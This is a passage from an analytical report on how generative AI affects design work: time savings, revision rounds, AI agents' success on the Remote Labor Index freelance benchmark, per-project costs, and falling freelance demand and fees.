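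The clients rated the AI-assisted advertisements 0.8 points more creative on a seven-point scale, and 1.3 points weirder. They saw no significant improvement in visual appeal, fit with their organisation or likely success in a campaign. The 155 online volunteers who also rated the designs found the AI-assisted ones 0.45 points more appealing, but were no more inclined to click on them. When the designers chose their own best work, 17 of the 36 picked an advertisement made with AI, which suggests that they didn't see AI as a clear improvement either.

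Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,310 non-designers from an online panel. Each worked for up to 40 minutes with either another person or an AI agent that could write text and choose or generate images. Teams with an agent produced 60% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. The advertisements were shown about five million times on X, where those from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall.

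That 60% comes from comparing people paired with an AI agent to people paired with another person. It doesn't measure the effect of giving a designer AI, because the human pairs could use the same image generator. An agency that normally assigns two people to a batch of simple advertisements might manage with one person and an agent, but it would still need somebody to improve the images.

Cavallin and Spagnol (2026), in *When Designers Sweat*, observed 16 professional designers for an hour as they designed a hand blender and showed it in three pictures. All used AI regularly and could choose their own tools. Some generated the pictures they wanted without trouble. Others repeatedly rewrote the same request, two of them on at least five occasions, and some of these attempts took several minutes. Fourteen of the 16 had little or no time left for final refinements. Before the task, the designers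 rated their usual satisfaction with AI results at 3.7 out of 5, but afterwards they rated their finished concepts at only 2.7. The study had no comparison group, so some of this disappointment may have come from the one-hour limit.

| Experiment | Tool and its date | Time limit | Time with AI | Work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues, designers | Figma Make, 2026 | – | 17% less, borderline | No expert ratings |
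| *The Double-Edged Roles*, students | Stable Diffusion 1.1, 2022 | – | More for ideas; 57% more for execution by design students | More creative ideas |
| *The Double-Edged Roles*, professionals | Midjourney 6.1, 2024 | – | 12 minutes more for ideas, 15 for execution | More creative ideas |
| Chen and colleagues | Tiamat, 2024 | 150 minutes | 24 minutes less | No significant change |
| Fu and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, 2023 | 25 minutes | Not measured | More creative, no more useful |
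| Ju and Aral | GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, 2024 | 40 minutes | Not measured | Better text, worse images |
| Cavallin and Spagnol | Designers' own choice | 60 minutes | Not measured | No comparison group |

Most of these image generators are now old, and some of their faults have become less common. For example, clients in the study by Fu and colleagues complained about illegible text, which is much less of a problem with current models. Today's tools would probably produce better pictures with fewer failed attempts. It is less clear that the pictures would suit the client's organisation better, since a newer model doesn't automatically have more information about a particular client.

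### Hours saved at work

Designers who use AI at work usually say it saves time. Li's *Survey* presents answers that a polling firm collected in September 2026 from 252 creative workers in marketing departments, all of whom used AI.

| Hours saved per week | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| 1–2 | 12.3% |
| 3–4 | 40.5% |
| 5–9 | 26.2% |
| 10–14 | 12.7% |
| 15 or more | 7.1% |

If we assume each worker saved the middle of their range, and those in the top group saved 15 hours, the average is about six hours, or 15% of a 40-hour week. That is close to the 17% Stewart and colleagues measured for designers, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The workers estimated their own savings, nobody checked the estimates against timesheets, and Li runs Magic Hour, the AI video company that commissioned the survey.

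Even if designers do save those hours, they don't necessarily finish a job sooner. About 32% of the respondents put most of the saved time into exploring their current work further, and 16% took on more deliverables. Similarly, in Designlab's *AI in UX & Product Design 2026 Survey Report* (2026), which surveyed more than 200 designers of apps and websites, 60% said that AI reduced the time they spent on routine tasks, but only 28.7% said that it helped them deliver designs faster.

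Logged hours are better evidence of time saved than people's memories. The design subscription company Superside compared the hours its staff logged on 200 AI-assisted projects with its own estimates for the same work without AI. *What We Learned From Our First 200 AI-Enhanced Design Projects* (Maggs, 2023) reports a saving of 39.55%, or 3,744 hours. If both figures cover all 200 projects, the average project took about 29 hours instead of an estimated 47.

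The saving is uncertain because it relies on Superside's estimates, and the company didn't do the same projects by hand to check them. If the estimates were typically 20% too high, the real saving would be 27%. Superside also sells AI-assisted design, and its early projects may have been the ones that suited AI best. Nearly half were digital advertisements, web graphics or social media graphics.

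Time savings varied widely between projects. Superside reports saving 90% on a set of illustrations for a pet insurer and 70% on a campaign with 114 versions of an advertisement. A social media campaign for the marketing agency Amsive saved no time because its style was hard to reproduce. Customers received the saved hours as credit for more design work within their subscriptions, so their bills did not fall.

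An agency that designs product listings for Amazon sellers had a worse experience. Bolzmann (2026), in *We spent 3 weeks testing whether AI could do our design work*, describes using AI for first concepts of the detailed picture sections further down a product page. A trained designer had to guide every version and could have designed the section in the same time. Bolzmann gives no logged hours. She also sells human design work, so her account is no more neutral than Superside's.

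The two companies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bolzmann's agency uses AI successfully for the main picture at the top of a listing, and advertises a method for turning a successful design into a new version in 15 minutes instead of three hours. Superside found that AI worked best on high-volume jobs, such as sets of advertisements or libraries of pictures. A client who needs 100 versions of an advertisement will therefore probably get a larger saving than one who needs a single design. The companies' experiences differ more on finding a style. Superside's team used an image generator to explore styles for the pet insurer's project, which had the 90% saving.

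### More options for the client to review

In Designlab's survey, 38.4% of respondents made more variations per project with AI, up from 21.2% a year earlier. Clients have noticed how quickly AI works. A designer interviewed for *GenTune* (2025), a study of people who design imaginary settings, said that clients now expect high-quality revisions every day instead of every few days. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) also reports shorter deadlines for pitches. Another designer in *GenTune* said that AI rarely captures exactly what the client wants, so the pictures still need a lot of manual work.

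More options can reduce the number of revision rounds if the client sees them together. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dow and colleagues in which people each made five prototypes of a web advertisement before the final version. One group received feedback after every prototype, and the other only after the third and fifth. The second group's advertisements performed better, including in clicks from real users.

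But both groups in that experiment made the same number of prototypes. With AI, a designer can easily send twelve options instead of three. Marketers in Filestage's survey spent about 20 minutes evaluating each piece of content. At that rate, a client would need an hour to review three options and four hours to review twelve. The client would probably dismiss the weakest ones faster, but a busy manager may still put off a long review for a week. Twelve options also give colleagues more to disagree about, and someone may ask for the colours of one with the layout of another.

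Repeated changes can cause further problems because the software sometimes alters other parts of the design too. *Design Generative AI for Practitioners* (2026) describes how generated designs can drift from the designer's original intention over several rounds. Bolzmann expects an established brand's design team to ask for about twenty changes to a generated picture. Each time her designers fixed something with a prompt, the software also changed something else, so they had to check the whole picture again. If each check took two minutes, twenty changes would add 40 minutes.

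The designer can limit this drift by making small corrections by hand or by using software that can restore any earlier version.

### When one more round cancels the saving

The tasks that Stewart and colleagues set are much like the changes that clients request in a revision round. Suppose a client's comments on an app would take a designer eight hours to carry out without AI. If AI saves 17% of that time, the designer finishes 82 minutes sooner, which saves the client $82 at $60 an hour. If the client then asks for another round because changes now seem easy, and the designer spends an hour and a half on it, the client pays $90 for it, more than the AI saved. The client also gets the app later, since somebody has to review the new version.

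For larger jobs, an extra round of revisions affects the delivery date more than it affects the designer's hours. The next table uses the assumptions from the three worked projects, including a three-day wait for each client response.

| Project | Hours saved by AI | Hours of work per extra round | Working days saved by AI | Working days per extra round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.2 |
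| Clinic website, content on time | 17 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 3.6 |
| Explainer video with generated clips | 42 | 4 | 5.25 | 3.5 |

With AI, the logo designer could do three extra rounds of revisions and still spend less time working than by hand. But after one extra round, the logo would arrive about two and a half days later than it would without AI. The website would still arrive slightly sooner than without AI after one extra round, and the video almost two days sooner. A second extra round would make both arrive later than without AI.

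Nobody seems to have published a count of revision rounds on similar jobs with and without AI, so it isn't clear whether extra rounds are common. None of the experiments included a client who could send the work back. The extra changes in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* were a designer's own edits during a single session, not new rounds of comments. Filestage's 2023 count of versions per piece would be a useful baseline only if a later survey asked the same question and separated work made with AI from work made without it.

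Opinions differ on whether AI reduces revisions. Some respondents to a survey for D5 Render's *AI in Architecture 2025* said that AI pictures helped clients understand a design, which led to smoother approvals and fewer revisions. Superside's *How to Reduce Creative Revision Rounds With AI in 2026* (2026) warns that general AI tools can produce work that doesn't suit the brand and therefore needs more review. D5 Render sells software for making architectural pictures and Superside is promoting its own tool for keeping work on brand, but both effects are plausible. A realistic picture can settle what a building or home page will look like, but the client may have more to correct if a quick picture is in the wrong style.

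Designers can keep the time they save by agreeing with the client at the start how many options and rounds of revisions the fee covers. Showing three good concepts in one meeting is more likely to shorten a job than sending a new batch every morning. Clients can also help by collecting everyone's comments before replying, because a designer who receives them one at a time may have to check the whole design after each change.

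Clients may not need a revision round for small corrections. In the Figma trial, product managers using AI took only a few minutes longer than designers working by hand. A manager who can edit the file could add a missing menu option in ten or fifteen minutes instead of sending a request and waiting for a new version. The designer would still need to check anything that affects the rest of the site, but could do so afterward.

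## Can an AI agent complete a paid design project alone?

In the most favourable worked project, the explainer video made with code, the designer still spent more than half the original hours. A client would save much more if an agent could turn the brief into acceptable work without a designer. In October 2025 the best agent did this on 2.5% of a large set of real freelance projects, and by November 2026 the best rate had reached 41.3%. A client who tries this now has a realistic chance of getting finished work, but will more often get something unusable and needs to be able to tell the difference.

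### 240 jobs that people had already done

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth about $144,000 in total. Video and animation, 3D modelling and graphic design are among the largest fields, and others include logos, web design, architecture and music. Most projects came from experienced freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for $41 on average.

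Each of the 240 projects consists of a brief, the files a freelancer would need, and the deliverable a professional produced. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs pull the averages up to 28.9 hours and, among projects with a known price, about $630. These freelancers earned a little over $20 an hour on average, about a third of the $60 rate in the worked projects.

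The index excludes work that requires photography, a team or conversation with the client. It also excludes most professional writing because AI could already do much of it. The index is therefore a harder test than a random sample of online freelance work, at least for jobs that a freelancer can finish without asking questions.

Three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find that it satisfies the brief as well. If the professional left out something minor, the AI may too. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the majority considers the AI's work at least as good. The researchers first tried checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

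The judges' 94.4% agreement in the 2025 tests is weaker evidence of reliable scoring than it seems, because the agents failed almost everything. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the scores is that the researchers rechecked every accepted deliverable. They also looked at 50 random projects and found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex and its faults harder to spot.

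### The agent's desk

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) describes how the index's creators tested newer models in July. Anthropic's models worked through Claude Code and OpenAI's through Codex, with an added tool that let them look at a screen, click and type. Each agent had a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Inkscape for vector drawing, GIMP for editing pictures, Blender for 3D models and Kdenlive for video. It could work on a project for up to 24 hours and spend up to $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run.

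A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the result with the brief. The first agent then made corrections until the reviewer approved the work or the money ran out. The Center added this step because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved the deliverables.

The first tests gave agents far fewer resources. Some had only an hour by default, and an attempt cost $2.34 on average. The better setup must explain part of the later improvement, but *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a reason to think it isn't the main cause. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more software and much more time than the first agents, and it scored only 4%. Photoshop doesn't run on Linux, so agents have to use GIMP, which Brand and Burnham consider less capable, and this may still hold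 them back.

### From six accepted projects to 99

| Model or agent | Results published | Automation rate | Accepted projects (of 240) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
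| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

*The numbers of accepted projects follow from the percentages.*

Some July news reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5's completion rate as 16.1%. The Chinese news site ifeng explained that this was an early figure, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

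Anthropic published the November scores in a table with Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, which was about two months old. After such a large improvement between versions, it is risky to assume that agents will keep failing the same projects for long.

The Center also found that longer jobs were no harder for the agents than short ones. An agent can take minutes to produce some illustrations or code that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician could transcribe quickly. A client therefore can't assume that an agent will succeed at a job because it is small.

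### Halloween advertisements and a tree-care video

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor the July update gives separate automation rates for graphic design, video or web design, but their examples show what went well and badly in each field.

Logos and simple advertisements were among AI agents' few successes in 2025. One client wanted two playful Halloween ads for Facebook, with supplied pictures of recipes, the words "Spooktacular Sale" and a coupon code. The agent Manus used an image generator to make ads that the judges accepted. The job suited an image generator because the client supplied the words, the mood was familiar and the ads needed only pixel images. The judges' training materials included a warning about agents that deliver pixel images when the brief asks for vector files, the same fault that makes a generated logo useless to a sign maker.

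Video was much harder. In one project, a tree-care firm called Skyline Tree Services wanted a 60-second animated advertisement that explained its process and won customers' trust. The agent received only a voice recording and had to plan the scenes, draw them in a flat style and time the movement to the speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed what seems to be the same brief in 2025. By July the newer models produced better pictures, smoother movement and a closer match to the recording, but even Fable 5's version was not good enough to deliver as finished work.

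Fable 5 also redesigned a ring with a different stone. The result at first looked much better than earlier attempts, but when the Center's staff examined the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, they found them crudely rounded. In both projects, the agent's work looked right at a glance but was wrong in a detail that a professional would have finished.

GPT-5.5 failed more seriously on a job for a client who had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of producing it from its 3D model. The 3D model itself was misshapen and had no surface materials. A client who looked only at the picture might have approved it, then found that the files did not contain the room it showed.

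Web projects can contain similar hidden faults. The Washington Post (2026) examined AI versions of an interactive data display from the index and found countries without data, overlapping text and colour keys that didn't match the map. Older models made these versions, and even in 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully completed one simple web visualisation. The index also excludes server-side programming, so a high score would not mean that an agent could build the physiotherapy clinic's booking system.

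The failures in 2025 were often much more basic than a badly shaped prong. In about 400 evaluations, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% had missing parts. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Poor quality was the most common problem, at 45.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some deliverables had several of these faults.

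Current models make simple graphics well. In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026) gave the model seven briefs, including a poster, a logo, a set of icons and some short animations. It did best on designs that could be laid out on a grid. It wrote the drawings as code without seeing the result, but corrected most of the faults after being shown one screenshot. It could inspect an animation only as a series of still pictures. This was a small test by one reviewer, but being unable to see movement would help explain why an agent can make an acceptable logo and still produce an awkward minute of animation.

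### An AI judge that accepted too much

Paying three people to judge every deliverable is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to do it. This AI judge opened the AI's and the professional's files in real programs and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human judges' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

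| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, while people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, people rejected the other 28. A client who relied on this judge would therefore have found at least 65% of the work it approved unusable. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at least 56%.

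The Center thinks the judge failed because it had the same weaknesses as the agents it judged. Catching the false bathroom picture requires opening the 3D file and rotating the model, and agents are still poor at using 3D programs. Better pictures probably also made the faults harder to find. When most deliverables were broken or incomplete, the judge could reject them without understanding design.

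The judge still ranked models much as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. A company could use such a judge to pick the better of two AI models, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to put a particular video on the company's home page.

The finding also means that a client can't assume a person would approve work that the reviewing agent approves, though the agent catches enough faults to be worth using. In *TASTE*, software also did little better than chance at predicting designers' preferences. Automatic checks are likely to become reliable for completeness well before they do for taste, because checking whether a file is complete is easier.

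### What an accepted project costs

A simple calculation turns the automation rate into money:

AI cost per accepted project = spending per attempt ÷ automation rate

If every attempt with Fable 5 had used its full $150 limit, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the average professional fee of $600. Anthropic's table doesn't give the spending limit for the November scores, but if it was the same as in July, the cost per accepted project has fallen considerably.

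| Model | Automation rate | Limit per attempt | Maximum cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $50 (assumed) | $240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $50 (assumed) | $235 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $363 |

The real cost is probably lower, because the Center set the limits high enough that most attempts would finish without reaching them. If an average Fable 5.2 attempt cost $75, an accepted project would cost $182.

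However, the average fee may be the wrong comparison. The six projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $1,720 in total, or $287 each, less than half the average. If agents succeed mostly on cheap jobs, they save clients less than the table suggests. The Center found no drop in success on longer jobs, which usually cost more, so this pattern may have changed since 2025.

There is a more basic problem with comparing $363 to $600. It would make sense for someone who had hundreds of projects and didn't mind which ones got done. A client usually has one project and needs that one finished. If the agent fails, the client still has to hire a professional:

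Expected cost = attempt + checking + (1 − automation rate) × professional's fee

The judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes checking, which would cost $11.40 at $60 an hour. The next table assumes that the client spends the same time checking, recognises bad work, and has a project of average difficulty for the agent. The table's highest fee is the cost of the index's average 28.9 hours at the same rate.

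| Professional's fee | Try Opus 5.5 first ($50) | Try Fable 5.2 first ($150) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $219 | $279 |
| $600 | $534 | $514 |
| $1,734 | $1,426 | $1,179 |

For a $600 project, trying Fable 5.2 first saves 14% on average. For the median project, at $200, hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper. With a more expensive designer, the saving rises to 32%. These are averages, and a client with a single $600 project pays either about $161 if Fable 5.2 completes it or $761 if it fails and the client then hires the freelancer.

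The index has its own measure of falling cost, called autoflation. It uses the cheapest successful method for each project but doesn't count money spent on failed attempts. On the assumptions above, the saving on the $600 project would be 31% by this measure instead of 14%.

Trying again doesn't necessarily help, because many failures have a lasting cause, such as a program the agent can't operate properly. If every attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts with Fable 5.2 would succeed almost 80% of the time. In the worst case, though, the model always completes the same 99 projects and fails the other 141, so further attempts only add to the bill. A client who sees a corrupted file should probably try once more, but if the characters in a video move unnaturally, another attempt is likely to produce the same problem.

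The client may also need more than 11.4 minutes to check the work. The judges could compare it with the professional's version and stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. A tree-care company would have only its brief and the agent's video. If the company missed a fault that people later saw on its website, fixing the video could cost more than using the agent had saved.

Turnaround is a stronger argument for trying an agent. With a 24-hour limit, a failed attempt delays the job by at most a day, and less if the agent works overnight. A successful attempt replaces several days of a freelancer's work on an average project and avoids any wait for the freelancer to become available.

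### Charts for Epoch AI's own reports

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tests models on the work its own employees do, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The staff would need to see 100% before they handed over a task.

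That 65% score gives credit for unfinished work, so it can't be compared with an automation rate. An agent could meet nine of ten requirements in every project and still have every project rejected. Hong and colleagues say that an employee who had submitted any of the deliverables would have had to revise or redo it. The requirements a model misses may also be the hardest ones, so finishing a job that scores 65% could take a designer more than 35% of the usual time.

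One task was to design a graphic in Epoch's house style, with many earlier graphics as examples. Fable 5.1 crammed in so much information that its graphic didn't communicate well. Epoch's own designer made a simple chart with much less on it. The model made a graphic as asked, but it did not learn from the examples how much information to give a reader at once.

When the task was only to make a basic chart from data, however, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The researchers therefore removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates the work. Choosing what belonged in the chart was still difficult. The models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at learning a pattern from examples. This matters for design clients because a company's past materials often show its style more fully than any written rules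 do.

Models have improved quickly since the first attempt, but not yet enough to pass. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, one of its researchers gave AI three kinds of work from his own job in February, and it failed at all of them. One was rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for employees.

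Fable 5.2 can thus complete 41% of the freelance projects in one test and still fall short in another. Epoch's staff know exactly what they want from a graphic and have to publish it under their own name. Many freelance clients are less particular, and to pass on the index, work only has to be as good as one freelancer's deliverable. A small business that wants a decent Halloween advertisement should expect more from an agent than an organisation with a strict house style should.

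### Jobs without a client

In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents are told not to ask questions. The briefs are supposed to make questions unnecessary. Freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the work, and the researchers then checked them for gaps and asked for any missing details. A designer starting a real job may have an incomplete brief.

For the tree-care advertisement, a studio would probably have asked what worries customers about hiring someone to cut down a tree, which services earn the most, and whether the firm already had a logo and colours. The agent had to guess, and so did any freelancer who relied only on the written brief. The researchers also had to replace real company names and logos with invented ones to protect the clients, so the judges couldn't consider whether a design suited the company's existing materials, as Epoch's staff could.

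Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI agents that score highly to change how people do this work without replacing their jobs entirely. Designers would spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. A client who knew what to ask for could also take over that role.

The lack of conversation can also make agents look worse than they are, because the judges accept or reject a single deliverable, while a client can ask for changes. A client who thought the ring's prongs were too round, for example, could ask the agent to correct them. If one round of comments fixed a third of the projects that Fable 5.2 fails, its share of accepted projects would rise from 41% to 61%. But comments aren't always enough. In Epoch's February test, the AI didn't complete one of the tasks even after the researcher gave two rounds of comments.

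A fairer test for design clients would start with the short, incomplete message that a business owner might send. An agent and a freelancer would both receive it, and the agent could ask questions, show a draft and respond to comments. The researchers could then count the owner's hours along with the agent's costs. If the owner spent five hours explaining and correcting a $200 logo, the agent would have saved them very little.

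## Have design fees and demand fallen?

AI cut the designer's hours by a quarter or more in each of the worked projects, but clients save money only if fees fall too. Demand on freelance platforms has dropped since the tools arrived, and some sellers of very cheap logos report steep price cuts. There is little evidence on other design fees, mainly because hardly anyone tracks the price of the same work from year to year.

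### How much of the saving reaches the client

In the worked logo example, an image generator cut the designer's cost from $1,320 to $960. The client's share of that $360 saving depends on how easily the client could hire someone else.

Suppose many designers offer much the same logo, all of them have the generator, and clients pick the cheapest. Rivals will undercut any designer who still asks for $1,320, until the fee reaches about $960. Below that, designers would earn less than their usual $60 an hour. The client gets the whole $360 saving, so the pass-through is 100%. If only one designer has the generator, though, that designer can charge slightly under $1,320 and keep nearly all the saving.

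Now suppose that a studio's clients want that studio and no other. Nobody would pay it $5,000 for a logo, but each $100 it takes off that price brings in the same number of extra clients. Economists call this straight-line demand. If k is the number of clients gained per dollar, then:

Profit = (fee − cost) × k × ($5,000 − fee)

The profit is zero when the fee equals the cost, because the studio earns nothing on each logo, and zero again at $5,000, because it has no clients. The curve between those points is symmetrical, so the profit is highest exactly halfway:

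Best fee = ($5,000 + cost) ÷ 2

| Seller | Fee before AI | Fee with AI | Client's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of many similar designers | $1,320 | $960 | $360 (27%) |
| Studio with no close rival | $3,160 | $2,980 | $180 (6%) |

The studio passes on half of its saving to clients because this increases its profit. Each extra client is now more profitable, so the studio gains by lowering its fee a little to attract about 10% more of them. The share passed on depends on the demand curve being a straight line, and a curve of another shape could make it higher or lower.

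Cheap logos on freelance platforms are close to the first case, because a client can compare dozens of sellers in an evening and may see little difference between them. A sought-after brand studio is closer to the second. Most web designers are somewhere in between. Several of them could build the physiotherapy clinic's website, but an owner who trusts one of them won't switch to save $50.

Even a specialist who bills by the hour can keep part of the saving. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) describes Marcus Grimm, a marketing automation expert whom the freelance platform Upwork has used as an example. With AI, Grimm needed five hours a week per client instead of ten. He went from about four clients to eight and quoted some new ones a 20% higher rate. A client on the new rate pays 40% less per week than a client did before. If we value Grimm's time at his old rate, his cost per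 client fell by 50%, so he passed on 80% of the saving. Grimm isn't a designer, and Upwork had an incentive to pick a success story, but in his case the client's bill fell while the freelancer's hourly pay rose.

### What happened when the first tools arrived

Economists looked to freelance platforms for early effects of generative AI because clients there can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Xiang Hui, one of those economists, said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), "There is little friction in this marketplace."

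Demirci, Hannane and Zhu's *Who Is AI Replacing?* counted job posts on a large platform before and after generative AI tools appeared, and compared work that AI could do with more manual work. According to Hasan's *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), the study found that posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. The Decoder reports that posts for audio and video editing hardly changed and that people in those fields rarely searched for AI tools. Video generators were still very poor at the time, so that result has little bearing on explainer videos today.

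Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork instead of counting job posts. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports that they studied 92,547 writers, who got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less per month in the first few months after ChatGPT's release. The most experienced writers lost the most. The economists also found lower employment and earnings among freelancers whose work was exposed to image generators.

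The 17% and 2% falls differ partly because the first is based on job posts and the second on the work individual freelancers got. Some posts never lead to a contract, so posts can fall without anyone losing work, and freelancers who find less work of one kind can take on another. Hui and his colleagues, who tracked the freelancers, also covered a shorter period, when fewer clients had tried the tools. The 17% is therefore the better guide to how many image jobs clients offered, while the freelancer results better show what happened to people who were already working.

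The writers' earnings fell by more than their number of jobs, which works out to about 3% less income per job. This could mean lower fees, shorter jobs or the loss of a few big ones.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied competition between sellers using every job post, bid and transaction on one large platform from September 2021 to August 2023. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, job posts fell faster than the number of freelancers, so each job attracted more bids. Competition increased most in programming, because ChatGPT helped people from other fields write code. They had a good reason to switch, since the average programming job paid about $345, compared with $239 for other jobs. Anyone who builds websites by hand therefore faced more rivals for fewer jobs, which should push pass-through towards 100%.

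### Why the average fee can mislead

The Decoder reports that client budgets in the job posts Demirci and her colleagues studied rose by 5.71% after ChatGPT's release. The posts also required 2.18% more skills, which suggests that budgets rose because the simplest jobs had dropped out, rather than because freelancers had become more expensive.

A made-up example shows how far this can distort an average. Ten clients order designs, five for $200 each and five for $1,000 each, so the average fee is $600. Then four of the clients with small jobs make their own designs with AI instead, and competition lowers the price of the large jobs to $900 each. The six remaining jobs cost $4,700 in total, so the average fee has risen by 31% to $783, even though no job has become more expensive.

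| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fee of the jobs sold | $600 | $783 | +31% |
| Average fee for the original ten jobs at the new prices | $600 | $550 | −8% |
| Average fee per client, counting four who pay nothing | $600 | $470 | −22% |

The second row shows whether design has become cheaper to buy, because it keeps the mix of jobs the same. The third shows what the ten clients now spend on designers, but it leaves out the time of the four who do the work themselves.

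Upwork's results may be an example of this. In its first-quarter results for 2026, Upwork (2026) reported that total spending on the platform was about the same as a year earlier, at $987.1 million, while spending per active client had risen 5% to $5,138. According to GigRadar's *Upwork Market Report 2026* (2026), the number of active clients fell 6% in 2025. If the clients who left were mostly small spenders, average spending per client would rise even if none of the remaining clients paid higher fees or ordered more work.

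Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production increased by 90% in a year, while revenue per contract fell by 13%. The fall could mean that freelancers had to lower their fees or that the new orders were smaller, and these figures can't distinguish between the two. If the original contracts kept their value, new contracts worth 27% less on average would account for the whole fall.

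### Which jobs are disappearing

In the spring of 2026, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told investors that faster adoption of AI had reduced client activity in contracts of $500 and below (Upwork, 2026). Larger contracts had also slowed, but Brown attributed that to worries about war. Barchart's *Upwork Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* quotes her describing AI's overall effect on the company as "marginally a net headwind". Upwork is unlikely to invent a decline in freelance work, since its business depends on it, but it might prefer to blame AI or the war for clients who left for other reasons.

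Many freelance logos cost less than $500, while a freelancer's brochure website or a custom explainer video usually costs more. If Brown is right, the drop in demand should be much greater for simple logos, banners and posters than for brochure websites and explainer videos.

Other figures fit her account. Huxiu cites counts by Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork posts, showing that posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories of work in 2025. In the first half of 2026, posts for entry-level freelancers fell by 29.3%, from 106,485 to 75,268, while posts overall fell by 19.1%. On Fiverr, a rival platform, the number of active buyers fell by 21.9% in a year, but the number who completed projects worth over $1,000 rose by 13%.

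GigRadar (2026), however, found the opposite pattern in the second quarter of 2026. Posts for fixed-price jobs under $100 fell by 12.2% from the previous quarter, the smallest drop of any price band, and those over $5,000 fell by 18.8%, the largest. The fixed-price market as a whole fell by 14.2%. GigRadar counted posts and Brown was describing contracts, so both could be correct. Falling budgets could also explain part of the difference. If a client who would once have offered $150 for a logo now offers $90, the job moves into the lowest band and offsets some of that band's decline. A single quarter may also not be typical, especially one in which large clients were nervous about war.

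None of these counts covers design alone, so they are a limited guide to demand for work such as logos. The 17% fall in job posts for image work is the clearest figure for images, but it covers a period when the tools could not reliably spell words in the images they produced.

Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that demand for AI video generation and editing grew 329% in a year. Percentage increases are often large for new skills because few people asked for them before, so this figure doesn't show whether clients are ordering more videos overall or the same videos made with AI.

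The loss of entry-level work could eventually raise fees for experienced designers, even if AI makes each job quicker. Beginners learn on small jobs, and some later take on large ones. If too few get that start, experienced designers may become scarcer.

### Price counts for more, reputation for less

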